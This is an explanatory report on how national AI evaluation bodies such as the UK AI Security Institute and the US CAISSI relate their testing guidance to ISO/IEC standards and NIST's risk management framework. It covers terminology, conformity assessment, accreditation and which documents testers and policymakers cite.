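# Aligning national AI evaluation schemes with international standards for AI trustworthiness

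## Standards, national evaluators and what it means to align them

The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and South Korea each have at least one government-run body that tests artificial intelligence (AI) systems or sets out how companies should test them. Some of these national evaluation bodies are research institutes that experiment on new models, and others publish testing toolkits for businesses. Meanwhile, international committees have been writing standards for trustworthy AI and for managing AI risks. A standard, in the strict sense, is a document that the members of a recognised standards body have agreed by consensus. Its use is voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to it. A framework is guidance that a government or an intergovernmental organisation issues without taking it through a formal standards committee.

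Aligning a national evaluation scheme with international standards means making its terms, procedures or results consistent with them. Countries do this for trade as much as for safety. A company that sells the same system in five countries would rather go through one set of tests than five, and a regulator can rely on a foreign test report only if both countries mean the same thing by a word such as "robust". Terminology is probably the easiest thing to agree on, but even the standards differ in the terms they use.

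### Who writes the documents

The main international committee on AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. ISO is the International Organization for Standardization and IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission. JTC 1 is their joint committee on information technology, and SC 42 is its subcommittee for AI. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the two organisations set up SC 42 in 2017 and it first met in April 2018. ISO now credits it with 59 standards.

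The members of SC 42 are countries, and its chair, Wael Diab, describes the voting rule as "one country one vote". A national testing institute therefore has no vote of its own and has to work through its country's standards organisation, such as ANSI in the United States or BSI in the United Kingdom. One of the committee's working groups deals with trustworthiness, and another, shared with the software engineering committee, deals with testing. Outside organisations can hold liaison status, which gives them access to the committee's documents. The European Commission, the IEEE and the OECD, which have all written AI guidance, hold this status.

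The European counterpart is JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. DS, the Danish standards organisation, runs its secretariat, according to the foreword of CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023* (2023). CEN and CENELEC have members from 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. JTC 21 can adopt an ISO/IEC text or write its own, and it cooperates with SC 42 under the Vienna Agreement, which lets the European and international committees share work. Some of its documents will carry legal weight because the European Commission has asked for harmonised standards to support the EU's AI Act.

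The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, publishes standards through its own procedure. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, set out principles for governments and developers in its Recommendation on AI.

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is harder to classify because it writes guidance, promotes it in standards committees and houses a national evaluation body. In the documents NIST collects, its framework is the one that other countries most often compare theirs with. NIST also coordinates US federal agencies' work on AI standards, and its account of that role describes getting its framework into international standards as a priority. *Super intelligence* (2017), a NIST topic page revised in September 2026, lists testing and evaluation among the agency's activities, alongside guidelines and standards.

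### What the documents mean by trustworthiness

SC 42's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". The committee's comparison of its own terms, *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, traces the wording to an earlier technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24028, *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), whose definition differs only by an apostrophe. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, one of its advisory groups had proposed the phrase as a common definition for all of its subcommittees.

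The technical report defines stakeholders broadly, as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, is affected by it, or merely believes they are. Their expectations may conflict. "Verifiable" means that someone can confirm with objective evidence that a system fulfils specified requirements, so somebody has to turn expectations into requirements before an evaluator can verify anything. The definition of trustworthiness does not specify who does this.

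A note to the definition gives twelve examples of trustworthiness characteristics: reliability, availability, resilience, security, privacy, safety, accountability, transparency, integrity, authenticity, quality and usability. NIST has seven, some of them pairs. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its framework, they are:

- validity and reliability;
- safety;
- security and resilience;
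- accountability and transparency;
- explainability and interpretability;
- protection of privacy;
- fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base on which the others rest, and accountability and transparency as relating to all of them.

The most visible difference is that fairness and explainability are among NIST's seven but not among the twelve examples. This matters less than it seems, because SC 42 offers its examples as illustrations, and the body of the vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), has separate clauses on explainability and on bias and fairness, as well as on robustness, controllability and predictability. Differences in the definitions of single words cause more trouble for test designers.

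| Property | ISO/IEC 22989 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Consistent intended behaviour and results | Performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions |
| Robustness | Keeping up performance "under any circumstances" | Keeping up performance "under a variety of circumstances" |
| Resilience | Recovering quickly after an incident | Withstanding unexpected events or changes, or degrading safely |
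| Explainability | Expressing the factors behind a result, to answer the question "why" | Representing how the system works, to answer the question "how"; "why" belongs to interpretability |
| Fairness | Outside the twelve examples, but with a clause of its own | One of the seven characteristics |
| Availability | One of the twelve examples | Part of security |

No finite number of tests can confirm that a system performs equally well under *any* circumstances. An evaluator can test a *variety* of circumstances, but must state which ones and defend the choice. Two laboratories could each report on "robustness" using a respectable definition and still measure different things.

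NIST took its definitions of robustness, accuracy, reliability and safety from another ISO/IEC document, the vocabulary published as *Trustworthiness* (2022), which defines trustworthiness itself the same way SC 42 does. A national body that wants to use "the international definition" of robustness therefore has to choose between two.

Neither SC 42 nor NIST specifies how trustworthy a system has to be. The 2020 technical report expressly excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement in context, and warns of trade-offs between the characteristics. Where data are sparse, for example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which affects decisions about fairness. Measurement can reveal such a trade-off and its size but, in NIST's view, not how to resolve it.

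### Vocabulary, process and test methods

The documents called "AI standards" fall into three layers that serve different purposes, and many claims of alignment hold for one layer but not the others.

**Vocabulary and principles.** ISO/IEC 22989, the 2020 technical report and the OECD's Recommendation give evaluators common terms and occasionally a rule. For example, ISO/IEC 22989 defines test data as disjoint from training and validation data, so an evaluator who follows it makes sure that the model has not already seen the questions. The rule is sound, but the definition includes no procedure for checking it, and an outside evaluator of a large language model usually cannot inspect the training data.

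**Organisational process.** ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard. It covers how an organisation runs its AI work and does not set test results that a product must achieve. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk. NIST's framework also belongs in this layer. Its item MEASURE 2.1, as reproduced on the compliance site myctrl.tools, calls for an organisation to document its test sets, metrics and details of its testing tools. Under MEASURE 2.3, the organisation measures performance quantitatively or qualitatively and demonstrates it in conditions similar to those of deployment. These items specify what records to keep and what conditions to reproduce, but not which test to use, so a well-documented test could still be a poor one.

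**Test methods.** A test method is a procedure specified closely enough that two competent evaluators could carry out the same test. SC 42 has written some documents of this kind or close to it, including one on measuring the performance of machine learning classifiers, and the newer ISO/IEC 42119 series deals with testing AI systems more generally. ISO/IEC 24029-2, on the robustness of neural networks, shows how much more specific this layer can be. It covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof where ordinary testing uses samples. In a typical application the evaluator takes a classifier *f* and an input *x*, chooses a distance *ε*, and tries to prove that

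*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*.

In words, no change to the input smaller than *ε* alters the classification. The software either proves this statement, finds an input that disproves it, or runs out of time. The statement can be checked because it covers only inputs within a stated distance of a stated example, rather than "any circumstances". A proof about small changes to one image therefore does not show how the system handles rain on the camera lens. Proofs also require more computation as networks grow, and the evaluator has to justify the value of *ε*, since no single distance suits every application.

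National bodies also write guidance on methods without waiting for a standards committee. In November 2026 CAISSI, the evaluation centre at NIST, asked for public comment on a draft that it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the US administration is trying to make the replacement term for "artificial intelligence". Uplift is how much an AI system improves what people can do, and evaluators usually estimate it by comparing people who have the system with people who do not. The draft's subject places it with the test methods, but it has the status of a framework because no standards committee has agreed it.

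### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework, or AI RMF, in January 2023. Its use is voluntary. The first part deals with risk and the seven characteristics. The second, excerpted in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), sets out what organisations should do about them under four headings that NIST calls functions. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a guide by a US privacy advocacy group, explains them roughly as follows:

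- *Govern* covers top-level policy and the organisation's culture around AI.
- *Map* covers the context of a system, with its risks and possible benefits.
- *Measure* covers the assessment of those risks, with numbers where possible.
- *Manage* covers the steps the organisation takes to reduce risks and decide which matter most.

Suppose a bank wants to use a model to screen loan applications. Under Govern, it decides who is accountable for the model. Under Map, it identifies who the model could harm, perhaps applicants with unusual work histories. Under Measure, it compares error rates across groups of applicants, and under Manage, it decides whether to deploy the model, restrict it or drop it. NIST does not intend a fixed order, and the bank would probably return to Map after seeing the measurements.

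Each function is divided into categories, which are divided into a total of 72 subcategories. Each subcategory is a short statement of an outcome, like the two quoted above from Measure. NIST stresses that the subcategories are not a checklist. An accompanying playbook adds suggestions. For testers, the most useful may be the advice in NIST's *Measure* to start with the most significant risks found under Map, and to document any risk or characteristic that the organisation will not or cannot measure. This documentation would at least make the gaps in a test report explicit.

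On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, called SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. The new name follows the administration's change of vocabulary and does not narrow the framework to systems that outperform humans. According to *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026), an article on an industrial security news site, the draft keeps the four functions and the 72 subcategories and is backward-compatible, so organisations that use version 1.0 will not need to change much. It responds to the White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 and to more than three years of user comments. The additions include more on generative AI and agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), a clearer account of who does what in risk management, and greater emphasis on using risk management to gain AI's benefits. NIST is taking comments until 8 February 2027.

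The unchanged structure also matters abroad, because other countries have matched their own guidance to version 1.0 item by item. Most of those matches should still hold if the final text stays close to the draft, though any subcategory whose wording has changed will need checking. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* also commits the agency to keep aligning the framework with international standards.

### Evaluation and conformity assessment

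Evaluating a system is different from checking it against a standard, even when both use the same equipment. An evaluation measures or describes what a system does or how well it does it, and nobody needs to decide beforehand what counts as good enough. A conformity assessment checks whether a product, process or organisation meets requirements specified in advance, and ends in a finding that it does or does not.

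A study finding that a model makes novices 20 percent faster at a laboratory task would be an evaluation. It becomes part of a conformity assessment only if some document sets a limit on that uplift, say 10 percent. An auditor who visits a company to check whether it keeps the records that ISO/IEC 42001 requires is doing conformity assessment, but may never run the company's model. A third party that puts the finding in writing issues a certification.

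SC 42's vocabulary also distinguishes verification, which confirms that a system fulfils its specified requirements, from validation, which confirms that it fulfils the requirements of a particular intended use. The 2020 technical report explains verification as checking that the system was built right and validation as checking that the right system was built. ISO/IEC 22989 cautions that verification "only provides assurance that a product conforms to its specification". A system can therefore pass verification and still behave dangerously if its specification does not address the dangerous behaviour.

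National evaluation bodies that study the most advanced models mostly do evaluation in this sense, because no agreed requirement exists for many of the risks they study. The international standards system was built largely for conformity assessment, and SC 42 has worked on requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. Part of the difficulty of aligning the two comes from this difference in purpose, which better drafting on either side would not remove.

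### Ways of aligning

A government that says its scheme "aligns with international standards" may have taken any of several steps, which commit it to quite different things.

A country may have *adopted* a standard, taking the international text as its own. CEN and CENELEC did this with ISO/IEC 22989. The European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), reproduces the text without modification. Members had to give it the status of a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards by December 2023. India likewise adopted the 2020 technical report on trustworthiness. In the foreword to *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Bureau of Indian Standards declares the text identical to the original and asks readers to read "Indian Standard" wherever "International Standard" appears. Adoption gives the closest match in wording,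 but a country can adopt an entire vocabulary without changing any of its tests.

It may *cite* a standard as a requirement in a law, a procurement contract or the rules of a scheme. Citation makes a voluntary standard mandatory for companies or, in the case of the EU's harmonised standards, a recognised way for them to show that they comply with the law. The effect depends on the standard's layer. A government that cites ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to manage their AI work in a certain way, but not to reach a particular score.

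A country may *map* its own document to an international one in a table called a crosswalk. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists such tables for guidance from Japan, Korea and Singapore and for several ISO/IEC standards. Mapping lets a country keep its own scheme, and shows companies where work done for one document counts towards another. It is also the loosest of these ties. NIST cautions that a listing does not mean that it endorses the other document or that either document fully covers the other.

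It may *contribute* to standards by sending experts and drafts to the committees to bring the international text closer to national practice. This suits countries with testing experience and staff to spare, but it takes time because other members have to be persuaded.

Finally, it may have laboratories *accredited* against a standard. Accreditation is formal confirmation that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do a stated kind of work, and it allows one country to rely on results from a laboratory in another. It requires an existing test method, because a laboratory can only prove its competence at a procedure that has been specified.

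There are three views in the debate about how governments should combine these tools. Some people think governments should rely on formal standards, with accredited bodies certifying compliance. Others want each country to build its own testing framework and map it to the international documents. A third group thinks evaluators should settle how to test AI systems before committees write standards for testing. The three groups disagree about whether meeting a standard shows how an AI system behaves, whether different evaluators get the same result from the same test, whether committees that work by consensus can keep pace with the technology, and who decides what those committees' standards contain.

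## Which standards and frameworks national evaluation bodies cite

Government policy documents on AI tend to refer companies to ISO/IEC standards or to NIST's risk management framework. When the same governments' evaluation bodies explain how to test a model, they mostly cite NIST's newer drafts on measurement and each other's guides. They seldom cite formal standards, and then usually only as background reading. The exceptions include several of NIST's own documents, which help explain the pattern.

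### The bodies and their powers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in February 2025. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has more than 100 technical staff, and evaluates the risks advanced AI poses to national security and public safety. It cannot legally compel companies to share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They cite a Politico report that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation, as eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent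 Security Incidents* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with a September 2026 presidential order that imposed the administration's new vocabulary on all federal agencies. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still use the old term. Guides from other countries also still refer to the centre as CAISI, which is the acronym of Canada's institute too.

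Under the mandate set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems. According to NIST, it evaluated models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai in 2026. Its mandate also includes helping industry develop voluntary standards and working with other NIST staff to ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

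In June 2026 an executive order asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The White House finalised its testing framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, but had not published it when Conner wrote in mid-October, so other countries could not align their tests with it. It is unclear how much of this work will stay with CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*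 (2026), which relies on a report by The Information, describes a plan to transfer three of the agency's senior officials to the White House.

Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI security institute, DE-AISI, but it is not yet operating. It will analyse the capabilities and risks of advanced models and work with other countries towards common standards. Wählisch (2026) reports in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the government has yet to settle the institute's mandate, its relationship with existing agencies, or what happens when its researchers find a serious risk. He warns that an institute with no power to demand access may hesitate to criticise the companies it depends on.

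The institutes in Canada, Australia and France do not regulate companies. Canada's institute works with ISED, the federal industry department, and Australia's contributes to international guidance through the Australian industry department. France's institute, INESIA, coordinates existing state bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the metrology laboratory.

Arrangements vary more in Asia. Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government agency, and South Korea's is part of ETRI, a state-funded research institute. Neither has regulatory powers. Singapore also has a research institute, but companies there get much of their testing guidance from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the technology and media regulator, and the AI Verify Foundation, which maintains the country's voluntary testing toolkit. India's institute works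 mainly through universities and other research partners. In China, companies must file a security assessment with the internet regulator if they offer generative AI services that are open to the public and capable of influencing opinion.

The EU AI Office is the other body with legal powers, because it is part of the European Commission. Under the AI Act, the Commission can request information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine providers that break the rules.

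The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The UK coordinates it in 2026. Germany, India and China are not members in their own right.

### What the testing guides cite

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises independent evaluators on running computer-scored tests. Because members with very different institutions developed it together, it is probably the best single indication of what national testers regard as their common sources.

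The main source is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests that the US centre released for comment in January 2026. The Network presents its own guide as building on this draft and cites it about ten times, usually to point readers to more detail. The draft is only voluntary guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* attributes its practices to the centre's experience of evaluating models with American AI companies and to measurement research at NIST and elsewhere.

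The Network's bibliography has 27 entries. None of them is an ISO/IEC standard, an OECD document or NIST's risk management framework, and the main text does not cite any of these either. Nine entries come from governments:

- three from NIST, including AI 800-2;
- three from AISI;
- two from Singapore's IMDA;
- the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Two more come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, and one from the research organisation RAND. The other 15 are research papers, including one that AISI and the US centre wrote together. The only entry with "standard" in its title is an academic preprint.

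The Network cites nearly all of these as further reading. The European code comes closest to a requirement. The Network notes in a footnote that the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. However, these requirements apply to developers who have signed the voluntary code, and they concern the quality of the evidence without committing an evaluator to any particular test.

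The Network also wrote its own glossary. Its definition of an AI agent does not refer to the one in ISO/IEC 22989, which dates from 2022, and puts more emphasis on using tools and working in a loop. The Network's document is close to NIST's AI 800-2, but the two do not always use the same terms. The Network uses "capability elicitation" to mean adjusting prompts and settings to find out what a model can do, and notes that AI 800-2 calls this "performance optimisation".

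Earlier and later publications from the same group are similar. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight points on which the members agree, such as stating objectives in advance and making results repeatable, but cites no standard for any of them. The members had not agreed how flexible a template for test reports should be, which a formal standard would have to settle early. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which accompanied the July guide, singles out AI 800-2 as the most notable existing publication. It mentions standards bodies only as organisations the institutes will need to coordinate with.

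Canada's contribution also fits the pattern. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* refers readers to AI 800-2, the Network's guide and a report template from the US centre. It describes its proposals as consistent with the first two and does not cite ISO/IEC. Australia has not yet proposed a separate method in this series. Its Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) summarises the Network's guide and refers readers to the full text on AISI's website.

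None of this guidance is a standard in the strict sense, although people sometimes call it one. Granados Hernández's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, for example, uses the word for AISI's work. But when AISI first published its thinking on third-party evaluations, it wrote that it wanted to start an open conversation and did not intend to give robust recommendations.

### What the policy documents cite

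British policy documents give formal standards a much larger role. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* lists "global technical standards" among the tools companies can use to put the government's AI principles into practice. In a summary of the guide for its members, the trade association techUK (2024) names ISO, IEC, IEEE and the European telecommunications standards body ETSI as sources of such standards.

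The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) calls technical standards the "bedrock" of quality assurance but acknowledges that those for AI are still being developed. Its most specific example is an auditing service from BSI, the British standards organisation. BSI uses ISO/IEC 24027, a document on bias in AI systems, to measure bias consistently across audits. The roadmap suggests that certification against this document might be useful one day, but it does not require auditors to use it and does not cover the certification of AI products.

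In the United States, the central policy document is NIST's risk management framework, which adapts its definition of an AI system from the OECD's Recommendation on AI and from ISO/IEC 22989. Governments typically use the OECD's work this way, borrowing definitions and principles that are too general to serve as testing instructions. Japan, South Korea and Singapore connect to NIST's framework through crosswalks. Japan's evaluation guide also takes its main headings from the Japanese government's AI Guidelines for Business.

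The table brings these ties together. "Background" means that evaluators may draw on a document but do not have to follow it.

| Body | Legal power over developers | What it mainly tests | Standards and frameworks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | None | Most capable models, for security and public safety | Testing: NIST AI 800-2, partners' guides. Policy: ISO/IEC 24027; ISO, IEC, IEEE and ETSI in general | Background |
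| US: CAISSI, at NIST | None; voluntary agreements | US and foreign models, for national security | Testing: NIST's 800-series drafts. Policy: NIST's risk framework | Background |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | None | Advanced models | NIST AI 800-2, the Network's guide, US report template | Background |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | None | Advanced models | The Network's guide | Background |
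| France: INESIA | None | Advanced models | The Network's guide | Background |
| Germany: DE-AISI (planned) | Undecided | Advanced models | None yet | – |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | None | Models and systems | National guidelines for business, with a crosswalk to NIST's risk framework; the Network's guide | Background |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | None | Advanced models | The Network's guide; crosswalk to NIST's risk framework | Background |
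| Singapore: AI Safety Institute and IMDA | None for testing | Models and commercial applications | IMDA's own kit; the Network's guide; crosswalk to NIST's risk framework | Background |
| India: AI Safety Institute | None | Research projects with partners | ISO/IEC TR 24028, which the national standards body has adopted | Background |
| China: internet regulator | Compulsory security assessment | Generative AI services for the public | National standard GB/T 45654 | Requirement in practice |
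| EU: AI Office | Information requests, evaluations and fines, through the Commission | General-purpose models | Code of practice; harmonised standards will support other parts of the AI Act | Code voluntary; standards optional |

The evidence is stronger for the UK, the US, Canada and the Network as a whole, because it comes from what evaluators themselves wrote about testing. The links for Japan, South Korea and India run partly through crosswalks and standards organisations, which are weaker evidence of what their testers use in practice.

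### Where the pattern breaks down

China is the clearest exception. Its national standard GB/T 45654 sets security requirements for generative AI services. The standard is formally only recommended, but companies use it to prepare the assessment they have to file, so in practice it works much like a requirement. Because it is a national standard, it aligns testing within China but does little to align that testing with other countries'.

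Three other exceptions come from NIST. One is a test report in its AI 700 series (NIST, 2025), whose references include the risk management framework and three ISO documents, among them ISO 9000, the basic vocabulary of quality management. The report is part of ARIA, a programme that studies the risks and impacts of AI applications in use.

NIST is also writing a general document on AI testing that it hopes will become a standard. NIST's *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing Evaluation Verification and Validation* describes an overarching framework that would fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards on AI testing. A "zero draft" is a text that NIST prepares as a starting point for a standards committee. This one is meant to help organisations choose an approach that suits their system and their reasons for testing it, and will not prescribe particular methods in detail.

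NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft from August 2026, describes a method for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST links the draft directly to the risk management framework, which calls for a method of this kind, and intends it to work for everything from simple statistical models to agents. An organisation would use it to assemble its own set of tests based on what it needs to know.

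A smaller exception is that testing guides sometimes cite policy. One of the two documents from Singapore's IMDA in the Network's bibliography is a governance framework for AI agents. That framework is a partner's policy, however, not an international standard.

### Why testers and policymakers use different documents

The simplest explanation is that these bodies have different jobs. When Britain set up its institute, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. For example, testing whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon requires questions about chemical weapons and good answers to them, which no one will publish in an ISO standard that anybody can buy.

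ISED likewise recommends openness by default but advises evaluators to withhold dangerous datasets and methods for getting around a model's safeguards. Evaluators should also keep back a large share of ordinary test questions, since developers might otherwise train on them. ISED says they can share some of the sensitive material with trusted parties, including members of the Network. For such bodies, a small group of partner institutes is more useful than a standards committee. Their published guidance covers topics that are safe to disclose, such as how to keep records and report uncertainty.

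Customers of schemes that assess commercial products want a result that means the same thing next year and in another country. Procurement staff at a hospital buying diagnostic software, for example, are unlikely to read the supplier's test protocol but may well recognise an ISO/IEC number. According to the British roadmap, certifying assurance processes against global standards could help UK firms sell their services abroad. An international standard is useful to these schemes even if it is somewhat out of date, because much of its value comes from others accepting it.

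Comparisons within single organisations support this explanation. The department that houses AISI also produced the roadmap that cites ISO/IEC standards, so its officials know the standards exist. NIST produced both the risk management framework and, through its evaluation centre, AI 800-2. The NIST documents most closely tied to ISO/IEC deal with applications and testing in general, and come from outside the centre's work on national security.

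Singapore's contribution to the Network also suggests that its institute looks at more than dangerous capabilities. AISI reports that the institute wrote about how to test whole AI systems rather than the models inside them. The Network cites IMDA's testing kit when discussing how commercial aims affect the choice of metric. For instance, a company screening job applicants has to decide whether it would rather miss good candidates or interview unsuitable ones.

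Mandate is probably not the only reason. Some tests may have no suitable international standard to cite. A document on measuring classifier performance is of limited help to someone grading a model's open-ended answers, and the ISO/IEC series on testing AI is still new. If the lack of suitable standards were the main reason, we would expect testing guides to start citing ISO/IEC as more of the series is published. It does not explain why the Network passed over the ISO/IEC vocabulary, which was available and covered some of the same terms.

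Staff backgrounds may also matter. AISI recruits from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and researchers from such places are used to citing papers, which make up more than half of the Network's bibliography. If so, the gap would be easier to close, since introducing researchers to a standard is easier than changing their institute's purpose.

A recent development at CAISI could show how much the mandate matters. The centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to support the evaluation of AI at the procurement stage. Government buyers need requirements they can write into a contract, so this work may push the centre towards formal standards in a way that its security testing has not.

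The other is in Germany, where Wählisch describes a dispute about what DE-AISI should cover. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants a narrow research institute that concentrates on threats from the most advanced models. Researchers at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, want it to also cover privacy, human oversight and the use of AI in areas such as employment and healthcare. Bitkom's version would probably use the same NIST drafts and partner guides as AISI. The DFKI version would have to deal with products that the AI Act regulates, and would need European and ISO/IEC standards much more.

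## The case for formal standards and accredited certification

Many people who want national testing to follow formal standards work in the standards and accreditation system themselves. A company selling a product, a regulator deciding whether to allow it, and a buyer in another country may all want to rely on the same test result, though none of them watched the test. Supporters argue that all three can trust the result if the testers followed a method that a recognised body agreed by consensus, and if someone independent has confirmed that the testers know how to apply it.

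One benefit supporters expect from formal standards is legal certainty. AI laws usually require outcomes, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, without specifying how a company should prove it has achieved them. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), which announced the first European standard for the AI Act, describes harmonised standards as a way to turn regulation into "usable engineering practice". Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that without standards, every company would have to invent its own proof, and assessors would have to judge evidence that is hard to compare across companies.

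Equal treatment is another argument for formal standards. If companies choose their own evidence, the outcome depends partly on how well they argue and who reviews it. A common method should give two equally good products the same result.

Supporters also cite benefits for trade. Kuch and Kirmes, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, DAkkS, argue in *AI Certification* that accreditation lets countries accept each other's results as equivalent, so that a company does not pay for the same assessment twice. They say that a developer can use any test that helps to improve its own product, but an assessor needs one that works on many different products and gives comparable results on all of them. In their view, only standardisation can produce agreement on such a test.

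### From a legal requirement to a certificate

A law states a requirement, for example that a product must be robust. A standards committee then specifies what this means, ideally by giving a quantity to measure, a procedure for measuring it and a limit. A laboratory or certifier checks a product or a company against the specification, after an accreditation body has checked the laboratory or certifier itself. Many countries have a single national accreditation body, such as DAkkS in Germany or UKAS in the United Kingdom.

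Each of these organisations has to meet a standard of its own:

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Staff, equipment, validity of methods, uncertainty of results |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certifiers | Gathering evidence on a product, deciding on it, and surveillance afterwards |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Competence, impartiality and consistency of audits |
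| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Additions to 17021-1 for audits against ISO/IEC 42001 |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | How they assess laboratories and certifiers |

Accreditation covers only particular tests, since a laboratory that measures the accuracy of image classifiers well may have no competence in testing chatbots.

Kuch and Kirmes suggest that a certifier could assess an AI product by inspecting or testing the training data, testing the model, and auditing the company. The certifier follows a scheme, a set of rules that lists the requirements and how to check them, and keeps monitoring the product after issuing the certificate. Kuch and Kirmes argue that these general procedures already work for complicated products in tightly regulated fields such as medicine, so AI needs no new ones. However, AI does need its own schemes and assessment methods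 to include in them.

The certification of AI management systems is further along, because the requirements, the rules for certifiers and a way to accredit them all exist. ISO/IEC 42001 sets the requirements, and ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for those who audit against them, came out in July 2025, according to iTeh Standards' entry *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). The Indian accreditation body, NABCB, assesses certifiers using its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which includes an example of what the newer standard adds. A certifier may not sell consulting on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management to a client whose AI management system it certifies, because it might then audit its own advice.

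In the UK, UKAS ran a pilot in 2025 with seven certifiers, and another twelve organisations applied to follow. UKAS assessors watched audits in the UK, the United States, China and India. BSI, the first to finish, announced its accreditation in November 2025 and was already accredited by the Dutch accreditation body (BSI, 2025).

### Acceptance in other countries

A certificate is useful abroad only if people there trust the accreditation body behind it. Accreditation bodies deal with this by evaluating one another against ISO/IEC 17011. Those that pass can join an arrangement in which each treats the others' accreditations as equivalent to its own. Until the end of 2025, ILAC ran one such arrangement, mainly for laboratories, and IAF ran another for certifiers. A single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, replaced both on 1 January 2026, according to IAF's *Global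 Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). Regional groups still organise much of the peer evaluation.

UKAS sums up the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". This is roughly true of voluntary certificates. A buyer in Brazil who asks suppliers for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has little reason to reject one from a UKAS-accredited certifier. But the arrangement binds accreditation bodies but not governments. Where EU law requires an outside assessment, it must come from a "notified body", a certifier that a member state has formally designated for the task. The AI Act allows certifiers from non-EU countries to take this role only if their country has an agreement with the EU.

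National evaluation bodies could seek accreditation as laboratories, so that other countries could rely on their reports, or they could develop methods and leave routine testing to accredited companies. The second option seems more realistic for institutes such as the UK's AISI, which have few staff relative to the number of AI products on the market and handle material they would not want to share with an outside assessor.

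### What trade law requires

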